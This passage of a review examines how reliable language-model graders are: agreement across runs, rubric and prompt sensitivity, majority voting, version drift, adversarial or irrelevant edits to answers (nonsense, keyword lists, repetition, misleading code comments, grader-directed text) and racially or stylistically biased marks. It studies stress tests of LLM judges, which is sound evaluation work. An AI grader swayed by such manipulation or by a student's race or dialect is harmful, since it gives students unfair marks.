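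The three models' scores correlated at about 0.90, and all three misclassified the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about four. Some of the 89 labels may themselves be wrong, and the two-label scheme counts partly correct answers as incorrect, which makes many decisions borderline. Still, agreement among three models in three runs each does not prove that a mark is right.

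Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found the same when they ran one model, Qwen 2.5-72B, ten times on answers from this collection. When the model chose between "correct" and "incorrect", all ten runs agreed on 86% of the answers, but 19% of those unanimous decisions were wrong. With five labels, the runs were unanimous on 54% of the answers and wrong on 36% of those. Disagreement between runs can help to pick out answers for a person to check, but it won't reveal errors that all the runs share.

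### Changing the prompt or the rubric

Deng and colleagues also tested the model with rubrics of two, three and five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, because more labels allow more kinds of error. For example, the model often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct, which is not an error when both labels count as incorrect. A teacher who uses the same model with a more detailed set of labels can therefore expect less reliable marking.

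Marks can change even when the rubric's meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with a rubric in its original form, with the criteria in reverse order, and reworded. Agreement with human scores shifted most for methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. It stayed fairly stable for the paper's own method, which turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusts the distribution of the scores.

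An experiment on essays, which are longer and depend more on style, suggests that the rubric's wording can also affect how severely a model marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ranked 11 models from most lenient to most severe, then again with a paraphrased rubric. The two rankings were similar for Portuguese essays (rank correlation 0.89) but much less so for English ones (0.56). A model that a department chooses for its leniency may therefore not stay lenient if the rubric is reworded.

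Marked examples in the prompt are another source of variation. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) used GPT-4o as a fifth marker alongside four people on physics examinations. The four people had an ICC of 0.94. Adding GPT-4o without examples lowered it to between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on the temperature. With one example, the range was 0.78 to 0.92. These figures understate the model's inconsistency because four of the five sets of marks are human. More examples can help, as they did in the Hebrew biology study, but their order may matter. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2021 and 2022 in which reordering the examples moved older models from nearly their best accuracy to nearly chance.

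Temperature often matters less than the content of the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark physics answers at several temperatures. Its average error stayed at about 11% of the available marks with the correct solution in the prompt, 19% with no solution and 36% with a false one. These are averages over 1,151 answers, so individual marks may have varied more.

Setting the temperature to zero can reduce accuracy. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested this at Khan Academy, an education non-profit, on 900 typed conversations in which school students explained their mathematics. The models judged each student against two or three criteria, as three trained people had done. For GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, kappa with the human majority was 0.56 at a temperature of zero and 0.75 at a temperature of 1. For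 the full GPT-5.4, kappa barely changed, at 0.71 and 0.70 respectively. Developers who set the temperature to zero for consistency should therefore check accuracy too.

### Model, prompt and institution in longer work

Corsi and colleagues varied the model, prompt and institution, though they studied much longer work than short answers. They used 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, averaging about 1,300 to 1,700 words. Academic staff had marked them out of 100 for students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked them without any examples.

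The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three options for each of three features. A prompt could include no rubric, a short version or the full one. It could omit the usual distribution of grades, give it, or give it with a warning not to bunch marks in the middle. It could ask for a mark directly, for a judgement on each criterion first, or for a degree class first.

On the 153 assignments set aside for choosing prompts, Gemini's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Adding the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks and made almost no difference to the other two models. By contrast, the rubric text helped most models a great deal on ALICE's short answers. A likely reason for the difference is that a short-answer rubric lists what a correct answer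 must contain, while a degree-level rubric describes general qualities such as critical analysis.

The best prompt also differed between universities, but one of them had only 27 assignments for this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Corsi and colleagues therefore chose one prompt per model and used it everywhere. The table gives QWK with the staff's marks on the remaining 608 assignments.

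| | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| Average of the three marks | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.415 |

A trial at Cambridge alone would have favoured GPT, but GPT had the lowest QWK at both other universities. Marks varied most at Manchester Metropolitan, which tends to raise QWK, so the spread of marks can't explain the low figures there. Different assignments, different student writing or less consistent human marking might explain them. The study can't separate these causes because each assignment had only one agreed mark.

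Random variation between runs contributed little to the models' disagreements with staff, which were nearly the same each time. When the models marked each of 165 assignments five times at a temperature of zero, the five marks for an assignment had a standard deviation of 0.01 for Gemini, 0.05 for Claude and 0.73 for GPT.

### Marks drawn towards the middle

All three models used less of the scale than the staff did. When staff marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only about 3 on average. When the models' marks were combined, work that staff had given less than 50 got nearly 12 marks too many, and first-class work (70 or more) got nearly 12 too few. Marks in the low 60s were the most accurate. A model like this may be adequate for a typical student but will miss many fails and firsts.

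Some narrowing is expected because extreme human marks are partly due to error, as with the medical answers. If two markers' marks correlate at 0.70, a perfect grader's marks should have a standard deviation 84% as large as a single marker's. The models' standard deviations were 46% to 83% as large, depending on the model and university, so error in the human marks probably explains only part of the narrowing.

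Sunkavalli ran a better check on English essays with two human marks each, sorting the essays by the first mark and comparing the models' marks with the second. The models still drew marks towards the middle on two of the four sets of essays. They did not on a third, and on the fourth they exaggerated the differences between essays. Drawing marks towards the middle is therefore a problem on some tasks, but not a fixed property of language models. It may partly explain why GPT-4 gave credit to worthless short answers in medicine and withheld it from perfect ones.

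Bunching is also hard to correct. The prompts that warned the models about it did not make any of them more accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards restores their spread but enlarges every other error. After Corsi and colleagues corrected Claude's marks for its average severity, its QWK was 0.46 and its average error was 6.7 marks. Stretching the marks as well raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6. A department that looked only at QWK would stretch the marks and make them less accurate on average.

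### Majority voting

A common remedy for unstable marks is to run the grader several times and use the most frequent mark, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. It works well if the model is usually right and its mistakes are random. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the model marks one student's answer correctly in 80% of runs and another's in 30%. With seven independent runs, the majority mark is correct 97% of the time for the first student but only 13% for the second. Averaged over both students, the success rate stays at 55%.

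For numerical marks, a grader can average the runs instead. The expected squared error for one answer is then

$$E[(\bar{g} - m)^2] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of *k* independent runs, *m* is the correct mark, *b* is the model's bias on that answer, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs. More runs reduce the second term and leave the bias unchanged.

Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, measured the benefit on 18,000 responses to 20 college algebra questions. Each model received the correct answer and judged whether the response matched it. The table gives agreement with human grading.

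| Model | One run | Majority of ten runs | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.64% | 91.93% | 1.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 92.26% | 93.07% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.42% | 94.47% | 0.05 |

The largest gain, about 230 more correct decisions, required ten times as many runs. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 mini helped nearly three times as much. Language models wrote all the responses, so the results may differ for students' messier work.

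On some questions, majority voting across repeated runs did not close the gap between models and people. On question 6, people accepted 17% of the responses, while GPT-4o accepted 44% in a single run and 45% by majority vote. On question 9, people accepted 90%, while all three models accepted about 99%, with or without voting. A vote among the three models would hardly help there either.

Frohn found even less benefit from repeat runs at Khan Academy. Going from one run to seven raised kappa by at most 0.02 for any of four models, because each model's runs already agreed closely. For GPT-5.4, seven runs raised kappa from 0.701 to 0.714, while brief reasoning before answering raised it to 0.760 and increased the cost by less than a quarter. But brief reasoning made the two smaller GPT models less accurate, so this setting also needs testing.

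Combining different models should work better if they make different mistakes. Frohn describes a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues in which a combination of five models did better than repeated runs of one, though QWK averaged no more than 0.60. In Zhao and Li's study, averaging all nine scores for each answer produced 156 misclassifications, against 154 for GPT alone. In the undergraduate study, the average of three models was about as good as the best single model at each university. Averaging is useful when a department doesn't know which model is best, but it didn't remove the errors the models shared.

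All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the undergraduate assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. This probably overstates their shared bias, because each assignment had only one human mark. Where the staff's mark was wrong, three accurate models would also appear to share an error.

### What to test again after a change

A new version of a model can mark more harshly or more leniently than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian practice essays, marked out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. The smallest change was 19 points. If a school upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, the second group would appear to have done much worse.

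The practical safeguard is to keep a fixed set of human-marked answers and have the grader re-mark them after every change. *Validity Arguments* recommends also doing this in each marking period, since using the same answers distinguishes changes in the model from changes in the students. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change required about 100 essays. For short answers, the set should cover each question and mark level, since the grader's severity can differ between them.

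Any severity correction or cut-off has to be recalculated at the same time. Of the cut-offs Zhao and Li tried for separating correct from incorrect answers, the best was 3 out of 4 for GPT and DeepSeek but 2.5 for Qianwen. The bias can also go in either direction. The three models in the undergraduate study gave lower marks than staff on average, while Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people.

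The more a prompt changes, the more testing it needs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms to test whether an existing prompt is stable, but treats a prompt with reordered rubric items or a different framing as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. A department that restructures its prompt, or adopts one that worked at another university, should therefore repeat the whole comparison with human markers, including several runs on the same answers.

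Schools also need to plan for a model's withdrawal. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. If that happened between an examination and an appeal, the school could not rerun the original grader. A school can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model and the exact prompt and settings.

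## Experiments that alter the answer or what is said of the student

A grader that gives the same mark every time may still be responding to the wrong features of an answer. Researchers test for this by changing one feature and comparing the grader's marks for the two versions. A mark for content should stay the same if "evaporation" is misspelled, but should fall if the answer is changed to say that wind does *not* carry away humid air. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which concerns language models that judge code, defines robustness as giving the same verdict after changes that don't affect meaning, and bias as a systematic shift caused by irrelevant cues.

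Researchers can't tell from agreement figures whether a grader rewards irrelevant features, because these tend to occur together with good ones in ordinary answers. Better answers are often longer, so a grader that rewards length may agree well with markers until a student submits a long answer that is wrong. Editing an answer lets researchers change one feature without changing the other.

The design has two weaknesses. An edit can change more than the experimenter intended, and a prompted grader may give identical text different marks on two runs. To detect the second problem, careful experimenters also have the grader mark the unaltered answer twice.

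### Spelling and wording

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 answers, averaging 54 words, from a test of personal and professional skills. One question describes two students who disagree about how to run a group project, and asks how they could have planned it better. To grade an answer, models from the GPT-5 family check it for features such as ways of resolving conflict, and a regression trained on human ratings converts those features into a score from 1 to 5. Spelling and style are not supposed to affect the score.

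| Alteration | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| 10% of characters changed | 3.21 |
| 30% of characters changed | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters changed | 2.24 |
| Reworded in very simple English | 2.89 |
| Reworded in more complex English | 3.22 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added | 3.28 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
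| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Random typing errors made little difference to the average score until they affected about a third of all characters, at which point a person would struggle to read the answer. But an average can stay the same while individual scores rise and fall, and Walsh and Ivan do not report how many scores changed. They work for the company that runs the test. They also warn that less capable models may handle misspelling less well.

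Average scores rose slightly and fairly steadily with reading level, by 0.33 points from the simplest versions to the most complex. Walsh and Ivan consider such effects very small or negligible. Style may not account for the whole gap, because a language model did the rewording and its simplest versions, which averaged only 42 words, may have lost some content.

Older graders could also tolerate misspelling. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, cite a 2017 experiment in which adding up to 50% spelling errors to each answer did not significantly affect trained graders. Those graders used short sequences of letters, and "bambboo" still shares "bam" and "amb" with "bamboo". BERT may be more sensitive. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, found that typing errors in informative words harmed its performance most, although they tested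 it on sentiment analysis and question answering, not grading. If the same is true of grading, misspelling "evaporation" will reduce accuracy more than misspelling "the".

Neither result settles how graders treat young children's spelling errors, which are far from random. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy suggests that a GPT-style model may not recognise words that a child spells phonetically. Walsh and Ivan cite research in which trained human markers gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. An automated grader that correctly ignores spelling could therefore disagree with such markers, which would lower its agreement figure.

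When Deng and colleagues altered school science answers, replacing words with synonyms reduced a prompted model's grading accuracy the most. Typing errors and added filler words reduced it less, and paraphrasing whole answers made almost no difference. However, a program chose the synonyms, and in the two answers Deng and colleagues examined that the model rejected after such a change, the new words had altered the meaning or broken the grammar. A science teacher might also reject an answer in which "heat" had replaced "temperature", so faulty edits probably caused some of the lost accuracy.

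### Length, keywords and nonsense

Ding and colleagues wrote programs that produced 25,000 worthless answers to the ten ASAP-SAS questions. Some were lists of relevant nouns, such as "panda", "bamboo" and "koala" for a question comparing pandas with koalas. Others were correct answers with the words shuffled, strings of random letters, or fluent text that GPT-2, an early language model, generated from the opening words of real answers. The researchers gave these answers to two automated graders trained on students' answers and counted any mark above zero as a failure.

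| Grader | QWK on real answers | Worthless answers given credit |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.67 | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 47% |

The grader that agreed better with human markers was also much easier to fool. Shuffled answers were among those that fooled the graders most often, with up to 60% getting some credit. On one chemistry question, the support vector machine gave credit to more than 90% of the random strings because it had learned that certain pairs of letters, such as "kg", often occur in good answers. Adding worthless answers to the training data made the graders considerably more robust but did not solve the problem. The countermeasures also often reduced accuracy on real answers.

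Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024) report a similar experiment in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*. They trained support vector machines on three sets of English answers to the same question, then tested the models on the same nonsense, made from words in general English texts. The experiment shows that a model's QWK, whether high or low, indicates little about this weakness.

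| Training answers | QWK on real answers | Nonsense rejected |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 from school pupils | 0.49 | 100% |
| 300 of the same answers | 0.35 | 0% |
| 328 from online workers | 0.15 | 100% |

The grader that agreed least with human markers rejected all the nonsense answers, perhaps because 59% of its training answers had scored zero and it gave zero to anything unfamiliar. The grader trained on 300 pupils' answers gave credit to every nonsense answer. A teacher who trains a grader on a few hundred answers should therefore also test it on worthless ones.

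Making a wrong answer longer has also led BERT-type graders to accept it. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues report that the fine-tuned grader tested by Willms and Pado (2022) in *A Transformer for SAG* could mark a wrong answer correct when the answer was repeated once or twice. They also describe a 2023 study by Filighera and colleagues, in which inserting random adjectives and adverbs made a fine-tuned grader more likely to accept wrong answers. People found the altered answers unnatural but did not suspect cheating.

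Length affects graders differently. Among the older essay graders in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, one gave higher marks to about half the essays after the researchers added text, while another mostly gave lower marks. In Walsh and Ivan's study, repeating the whole answer lowered the average by 0.29 points. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without raising the average, but adding a sentence that promised a respectful and non-judgmental approach raised it by 0.17 points. The promise is arguably relevant to a test of personal skills, though a student could memorise it and use it in every answer.

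Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with empty ones such as "I don't know" or the single word "solution". Their prompted model gave no credit to more than 90% of them. When it did give credit, it was sometimes for an explanation the model itself had filled in from the reference answer. The model also rejected more than 90% of responses written to influence the grader instead of answering the question.

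Prompted graders did better than trained ones in these tests, but the comparison isn't fair. The trained graders that accepted so much nonsense were support vector machines and small networks from before BERT, and they were tested on different worthless answers from the prompted ones.

### Changes that should lower the mark

Researchers need to test graders with edits that should change the mark, as well as with irrelevant ones. A program that gave every student three out of five would pass any test that used only irrelevant edits, because its marks would never change.

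An obvious test is to negate a sentence, because adding a single word can reverse an answer. "Wind does not carry away the humid air next to the washing" has nearly all the words of a correct explanation, so a program that counts shared words would give it almost the same score. Language models should do better. *RubricRobustness* tested rubric-based scoring on two collections of AI-written answers, HealthBench and WildBench, by negating sentences, deleting text or adding irrelevant material. Negation reduced the scores sharply. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. That may be acceptable when marking for content, since a correct explanation with an irrelevant remark may still deserve full marks. AI-written answers are usually clearer than students', so a grader could miss more negations in real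 classwork.

Walsh and Ivan paired fluent answers with the wrong questions, so that a sensible reply about teamwork, for example, appeared under a question about ethics. Average scores fell from 3.11 to 1.69, but only 35% of the mismatched answers got the lowest possible score, so a student who ignored the question could still expect more than the minimum. When the new question tested the same skill, only 13% got the lowest score, though some of those answers may have contained relevant points, since good advice on collaboration can apply to more than one dispute.

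An answer about the wrong topic is easier to spot than one that gets a single step of an explanation wrong. A stronger test for the washing question would be an answer that says wind speeds up drying because it warms the water. That answer is on topic, uses the right vocabulary and sounds plausible, but gives the wrong mechanism.

### Edits that don't change what a program does

Code allows cleaner experiments than prose because a researcher can rename a variable without changing the program's output. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran such experiments on contest programs in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 problems and removed all the original comments. Six language models then judged whether each program was correct, without a reference solution or test results.

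The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of the models accepted as correct.

| Version | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| Variables renamed with random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| Unused function added | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |
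| Comments misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |

Renaming variables to strings of 24 random letters made both models more lenient, although most people would find the code harder to read. Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 24 percentage points for correct programs and 19 points for wrong ones, so the comments mainly made it stricter and only slightly worse at telling right from wrong. The table gives net changes, so more individual verdicts may have changed than it shows.

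Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages, but adding several did have one on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested this way. Eight unused functions raised its acceptance of wrong Python programs from 37% to 53% and of correct ones from 80% to 89%. Moon and colleagues link this to a general preference for longer texts. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging roughly halved the average effect of the edits on its verdicts for wrong programs, but also lowered its acceptance of unaltered correct programs from 80% to 64%.

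Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the rubric. A teacher who gives marks for readability should deduct some for random variable names, and one who marks documentation should penalise a false comment. Moon and colleagues asked about whether the program works, which neither edit affects. Unit tests would give the same result for every version in the table. The study did not cover changes in layout such as indentation.

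The best test for missed faults would be to insert a small bug into a correct program and see whether the mark falls. Moon and colleagues instead used real contest entries that had failed by giving a wrong answer, not by running too slowly or failing to compile, which is a reasonable substitute. GPT-4o accepted 37% of the unaltered wrong programs in Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 19%, but it rejected more than a third of the correct programs. All six models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming, so these error rates are probably out of date.

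### Descriptions of the student

The same design can test for discrimination. The work stays identical, and only the description of the student changes.

In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy asked ChatGPT to mark a third-grade pupil's story about an astronaut for spelling, punctuation and grammar. ChatGPT gave the story 1 out of 2 when the prompt called the writer a "White" student and 0 when it called the writer a "Black" student. Its feedback also changed, from "several" errors to "numerous" ones.

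The example is a single pair of marks, from one run of each prompt on one day in May 2024. ChatGPT's replies vary from run to run. If it gave this story 0 and 1 equally often regardless of race, one pair in four would show exactly this result by chance. The task was also to mark a story's mechanics, not the content of a short answer. Hardy says the example is meant only to show how easy it is to elicit bias. It can't show how often bias occurs, or even that the label caused this difference.

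A larger experiment in Hardy's paper used Khan Academy's assistant for writing education plans for children with special needs. Hardy varied only whether the child was described as Black, Hispanic or White, and analysed 69 plans. Small-group or individual teaching by a teacher appeared in 81% of the plans for White children but only 28% of those for Black children. Timers to keep the child on task appeared in 10% of the plans for White children and 48% of those for Black children. This is much better evidence that a racial label can change a model's output, although the model was giving advice rather than marking work.

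*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr that is closer to grading. ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples attributed to imaginary eighth-grade students who differed in race, social class and type of school. Its scores shifted subtly with those descriptions. The model has long been superseded, so the result is weak evidence about the size or direction of any shift in a current one.

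In the largest controlled test of a label here, Moon and colleagues added comments about the programmer's experience, such as "I'm new to coding", to the contest programs. The comments made the models less likely to call a program correct in 95% of the comparisons, and changed accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The share of correct Python programs accepted fell from 85% to 80% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Students who mention that they are beginners could therefore lose marks for a working program.

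Schools can avoid most of this by removing names and descriptions of the student before a grader sees the work, though the writing itself may still reveal something about the student.

### Second-language and informal writing

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the style of answers while trying to keep their content the same. They wrote 60 good answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made three altered versions of each: one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8". Two prompted models marked all the answers from 1 to 10 and were told explicitly to ignore grammar, spelling and style.

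| Average marks lost on essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Both models penalised style in essays despite the instructions. In programming, the changes made almost no difference. In mathematics, the only statistically significant loss was 0.40 marks, when Qwen marked answers with non-native phrasing. One such result among the 12 comparisons outside essays could easily be due to chance.

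The mathematics result is limited evidence against a style penalty, because both models gave nearly full marks to most answers regardless of style. A penalty might appear on weaker answers, where marking requires more judgement. The essay experiment had human scores for the questions but not for each altered version, so it had no independent check that a slangy essay still made its argument as well as the original. Short written explanations fall between the two kinds of work, since they usually have definite correct points, as in mathematics, but students need several sentences to express them. It is therefore unclear whether either result applies to such explanations.

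Informal language also differs from dialect. Hardy cites studies in which language models showed bias in response to African-American English, but those studies did not examine short-answer grading. A direct test would compare answers with the same scientific content in two dialects and have speakers of both check that the meaning was the same.

### Gaps in marks and gaps in error

Editing an answer isolates the effect of one change, but to find out whether a grader treats groups fairly in practice, researchers have to compare its marks for real students. A difference in average marks is not enough to show bias. Suppose human markers give native speakers an average of 6 out of 10 and second-language students an average of 5. A grader that gives the same averages reproduces the gap without adding to it. A grader that gives both groups an average of 5.5 removes the gap, but if the human markers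 are right, its marks are on average half a mark too low for native speakers and half a mark too high for second-language students.

The relevant quantity is the gap in error:

$$\text{gap in error} = (\bar{g}_A - \bar{m}_A) - (\bar{g}_B - \bar{m}_B)$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the grader's average mark and $\bar{m}$ the markers' average, for groups *A* and *B*. It is 0 for the first grader and −1 for the second. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) takes a similar approach, comparing how often a model's grade differs from the human one for boys and girls, and for students who do and don't speak English at home. Such error rates ignore direction, though. A grader could be wrong equally often for both groups while marking one too high and the other too low.

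The largest study of error by group uses essays, where style legitimately counts for more. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) had GPT-4o mark more than 25,000 essays and guess each writer's gender and first language from the text. Overall, the study found no significant difference in scoring error between male and female students. Errors for non-native speakers increased when GPT-4o correctly identified them as non-native, though at least one set of essays showed the reverse.

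Recognising a non-native speaker may not have caused the errors, because essays that GPT-4o could identify probably had more unusual phrasing, which may have made them harder to mark anyway. Jadhav and colleagues' reworded answers support the idea that phrasing alone can lower marks, at least in essays.

A grader's error can differ between groups of students even if the grader does not react to writing style. Several models in earlier studies were least accurate on partly correct answers, so a group that writes more of these will receive more wrong marks. Biased human marks also distort the measured gap in error, just as they distort agreement figures. If markers penalised non-native phrasing, a grader that ignored it would appear to favour second-language students.

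## Sending doubtful answers to a person

Several of the models described earlier were accurate on complete answers but much less accurate on partly correct ones. A school can therefore use what researchers call selective review, accepting automated marks only where the grader is likely to be right and having a person mark the rest.

### Coverage, error and calibration

The grader marks every answer, and a program calculates a confidence value for each mark, usually between 0 and 1. The school accepts marks whose confidence reaches a threshold set in advance and sends the other answers to a human marker. In an earlier example, an encoder gave the washing answer probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 for levels 0, 1 and 2, so it chose level 1 with a confidence of 0.67. If the threshold is 0.8, this answer goes to a human marker.

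Two figures describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted marks}}{\text{all answers}} \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\text{wrong accepted marks}}{\text{accepted marks}}$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of answers the program marks without a person. It also lowers the error rate on those answers if wrong marks tend to have low confidence. Neither figure means much alone, because a program can reach a very low error rate by marking only blank answers and sending the rest to a person.

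Confidence values are well calibrated if they match how often the marks are right, so that marks with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A teacher can then predict how many accepted marks will be wrong. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that the values will help the teacher choose which answers to check. A grader that is right 70% of the time and gives every mark 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values don't distinguish right marks from wrong ones. Another grader might give all its right marks 99% confidence and all its wrong ones 95%. It is poorly calibrated, but a teacher who checked every mark below 97% would find all the wrong marks without having to check any right ones.

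Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, describe several ways to choose a threshold. One system from 2022 uses answers that people have already marked to set a threshold that keeps the error below a chosen limit. Other researchers choose the threshold that maximises a statistical score, such as F1, for finding wrong marks. F1 treats an unnecessary check and a wrong mark that reaches a student as equally bad. Few schools would agree, so it makes more sense to decide how much error is tolerable and then choose the threshold with the highest coverage within that limit.

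### Where confidence values come from

An encoder already calculates a probability for every possible grade, so measuring its confidence takes no extra computation. Its confidence can be too high on unfamiliar questions, but developers can adjust the probabilities using a sample of human-marked answers.

The simplest way to estimate a prompted language model's confidence is to ask for it along with the mark. A developer with access to the model's internal scores can instead calculate the probability of each possible mark. Another method, which works with any model, is to run it several times and count how often it gives the same mark. This multiplies the computation needed, as does having several different models mark each answer.

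In May 2026, Cong and colleagues compared the three methods that use a single model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, classify 4,562 answers from SciEntsBank as correct or incorrect. They recalibrated each confidence measure on a tenth of the answers, using the human labels, and tested it on the rest.

They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the outcome. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error:

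$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The table also shows the largest gap in any group and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is correct and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Lower values are better in every column.

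| Source of confidence | Brier score | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Probability of the label | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| All three combined | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| All three, plus similar answers | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Agreement between runs had the smallest average gap, but in one group it was off by 28 percentage points. Label probability did worst overall, possibly because it was calculated directly after the prompt, without the reasoning this model normally writes before it answers. It may therefore not reflect the mark the model finally gave.

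The best measure combined all three with the length of the answer and information about similar answers. For the last of these, Cong and colleagues grouped the human-labelled answers by meaning and measured how mixed the labels were in each group. A group got the maximum value of 1 if people had labelled half of its answers as correct, and 0.47 if they had labelled nine in ten as correct. Each new answer took the value of the nearest group.

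The model marked 70.4% of all answers correctly. When the combined measure removed the least certain 40%, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. For 1,000 answers, that means accepting 600 of the model's marks, of which about 60 are wrong, and sending 400 answers to people. Those 400 would include about 236 of the model's 296 errors, or about 80%.

The true saving is a little smaller, because people also have to label the answers used for calibration. In this experiment they would have marked 46% of all the answers, not 40%. The combined measure also does more than estimate the model's uncertainty. In effect, it works as another grader, trained on human marks. By these figures, the model's label was wrong on 59% of the answers set aside for people, so reversing it would have been right more often than keeping it.

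Cong and colleagues attribute mixed labels to ambiguity in students' answers that no better model could remove. This is probably only partly true, because they grouped the answers without regard to the question, and the same sentence can be right for one question and wrong for another. The measure may still be useful, but they tested it with only one model and one collection.

### Measuring disagreement between runs

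*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 measures of agreement between runs on 14 sets of answers, using 14 models that each marked every answer five times. Some measures used only the marks, such as the share of runs that gave the most common mark. Others compared the wording or meaning of the explanations that the model wrote alongside its marks.

On average, the measures based on marks alone were better at picking out wrong marks. The best was entropy, which is zero when all the runs agree and rises as the marks spread over more levels. But the ranking varied a good deal between questions, more than between models or types of prompt. Li and colleagues report average ranks, which don't show how large the differences were.

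For Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model tested, comparing explanations worked better than comparing marks on the two public collections. The paper attributes this to the model's more coherent explanations. Another likely reason is that a strong model often gives an answer the same mark all five times, so the marks can't be used to rank those answers, while the explanations still differ.

### Selective review in a programming course

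Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) report the fullest test of selective review in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*. They tested their method, SURE, on 46 psychology students' answers to 130 coding exercises and open questions from an introductory programming course in Amsterdam. Marks ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b) marked every answer 20 times. The most frequent mark became the automated grader's mark, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence value.

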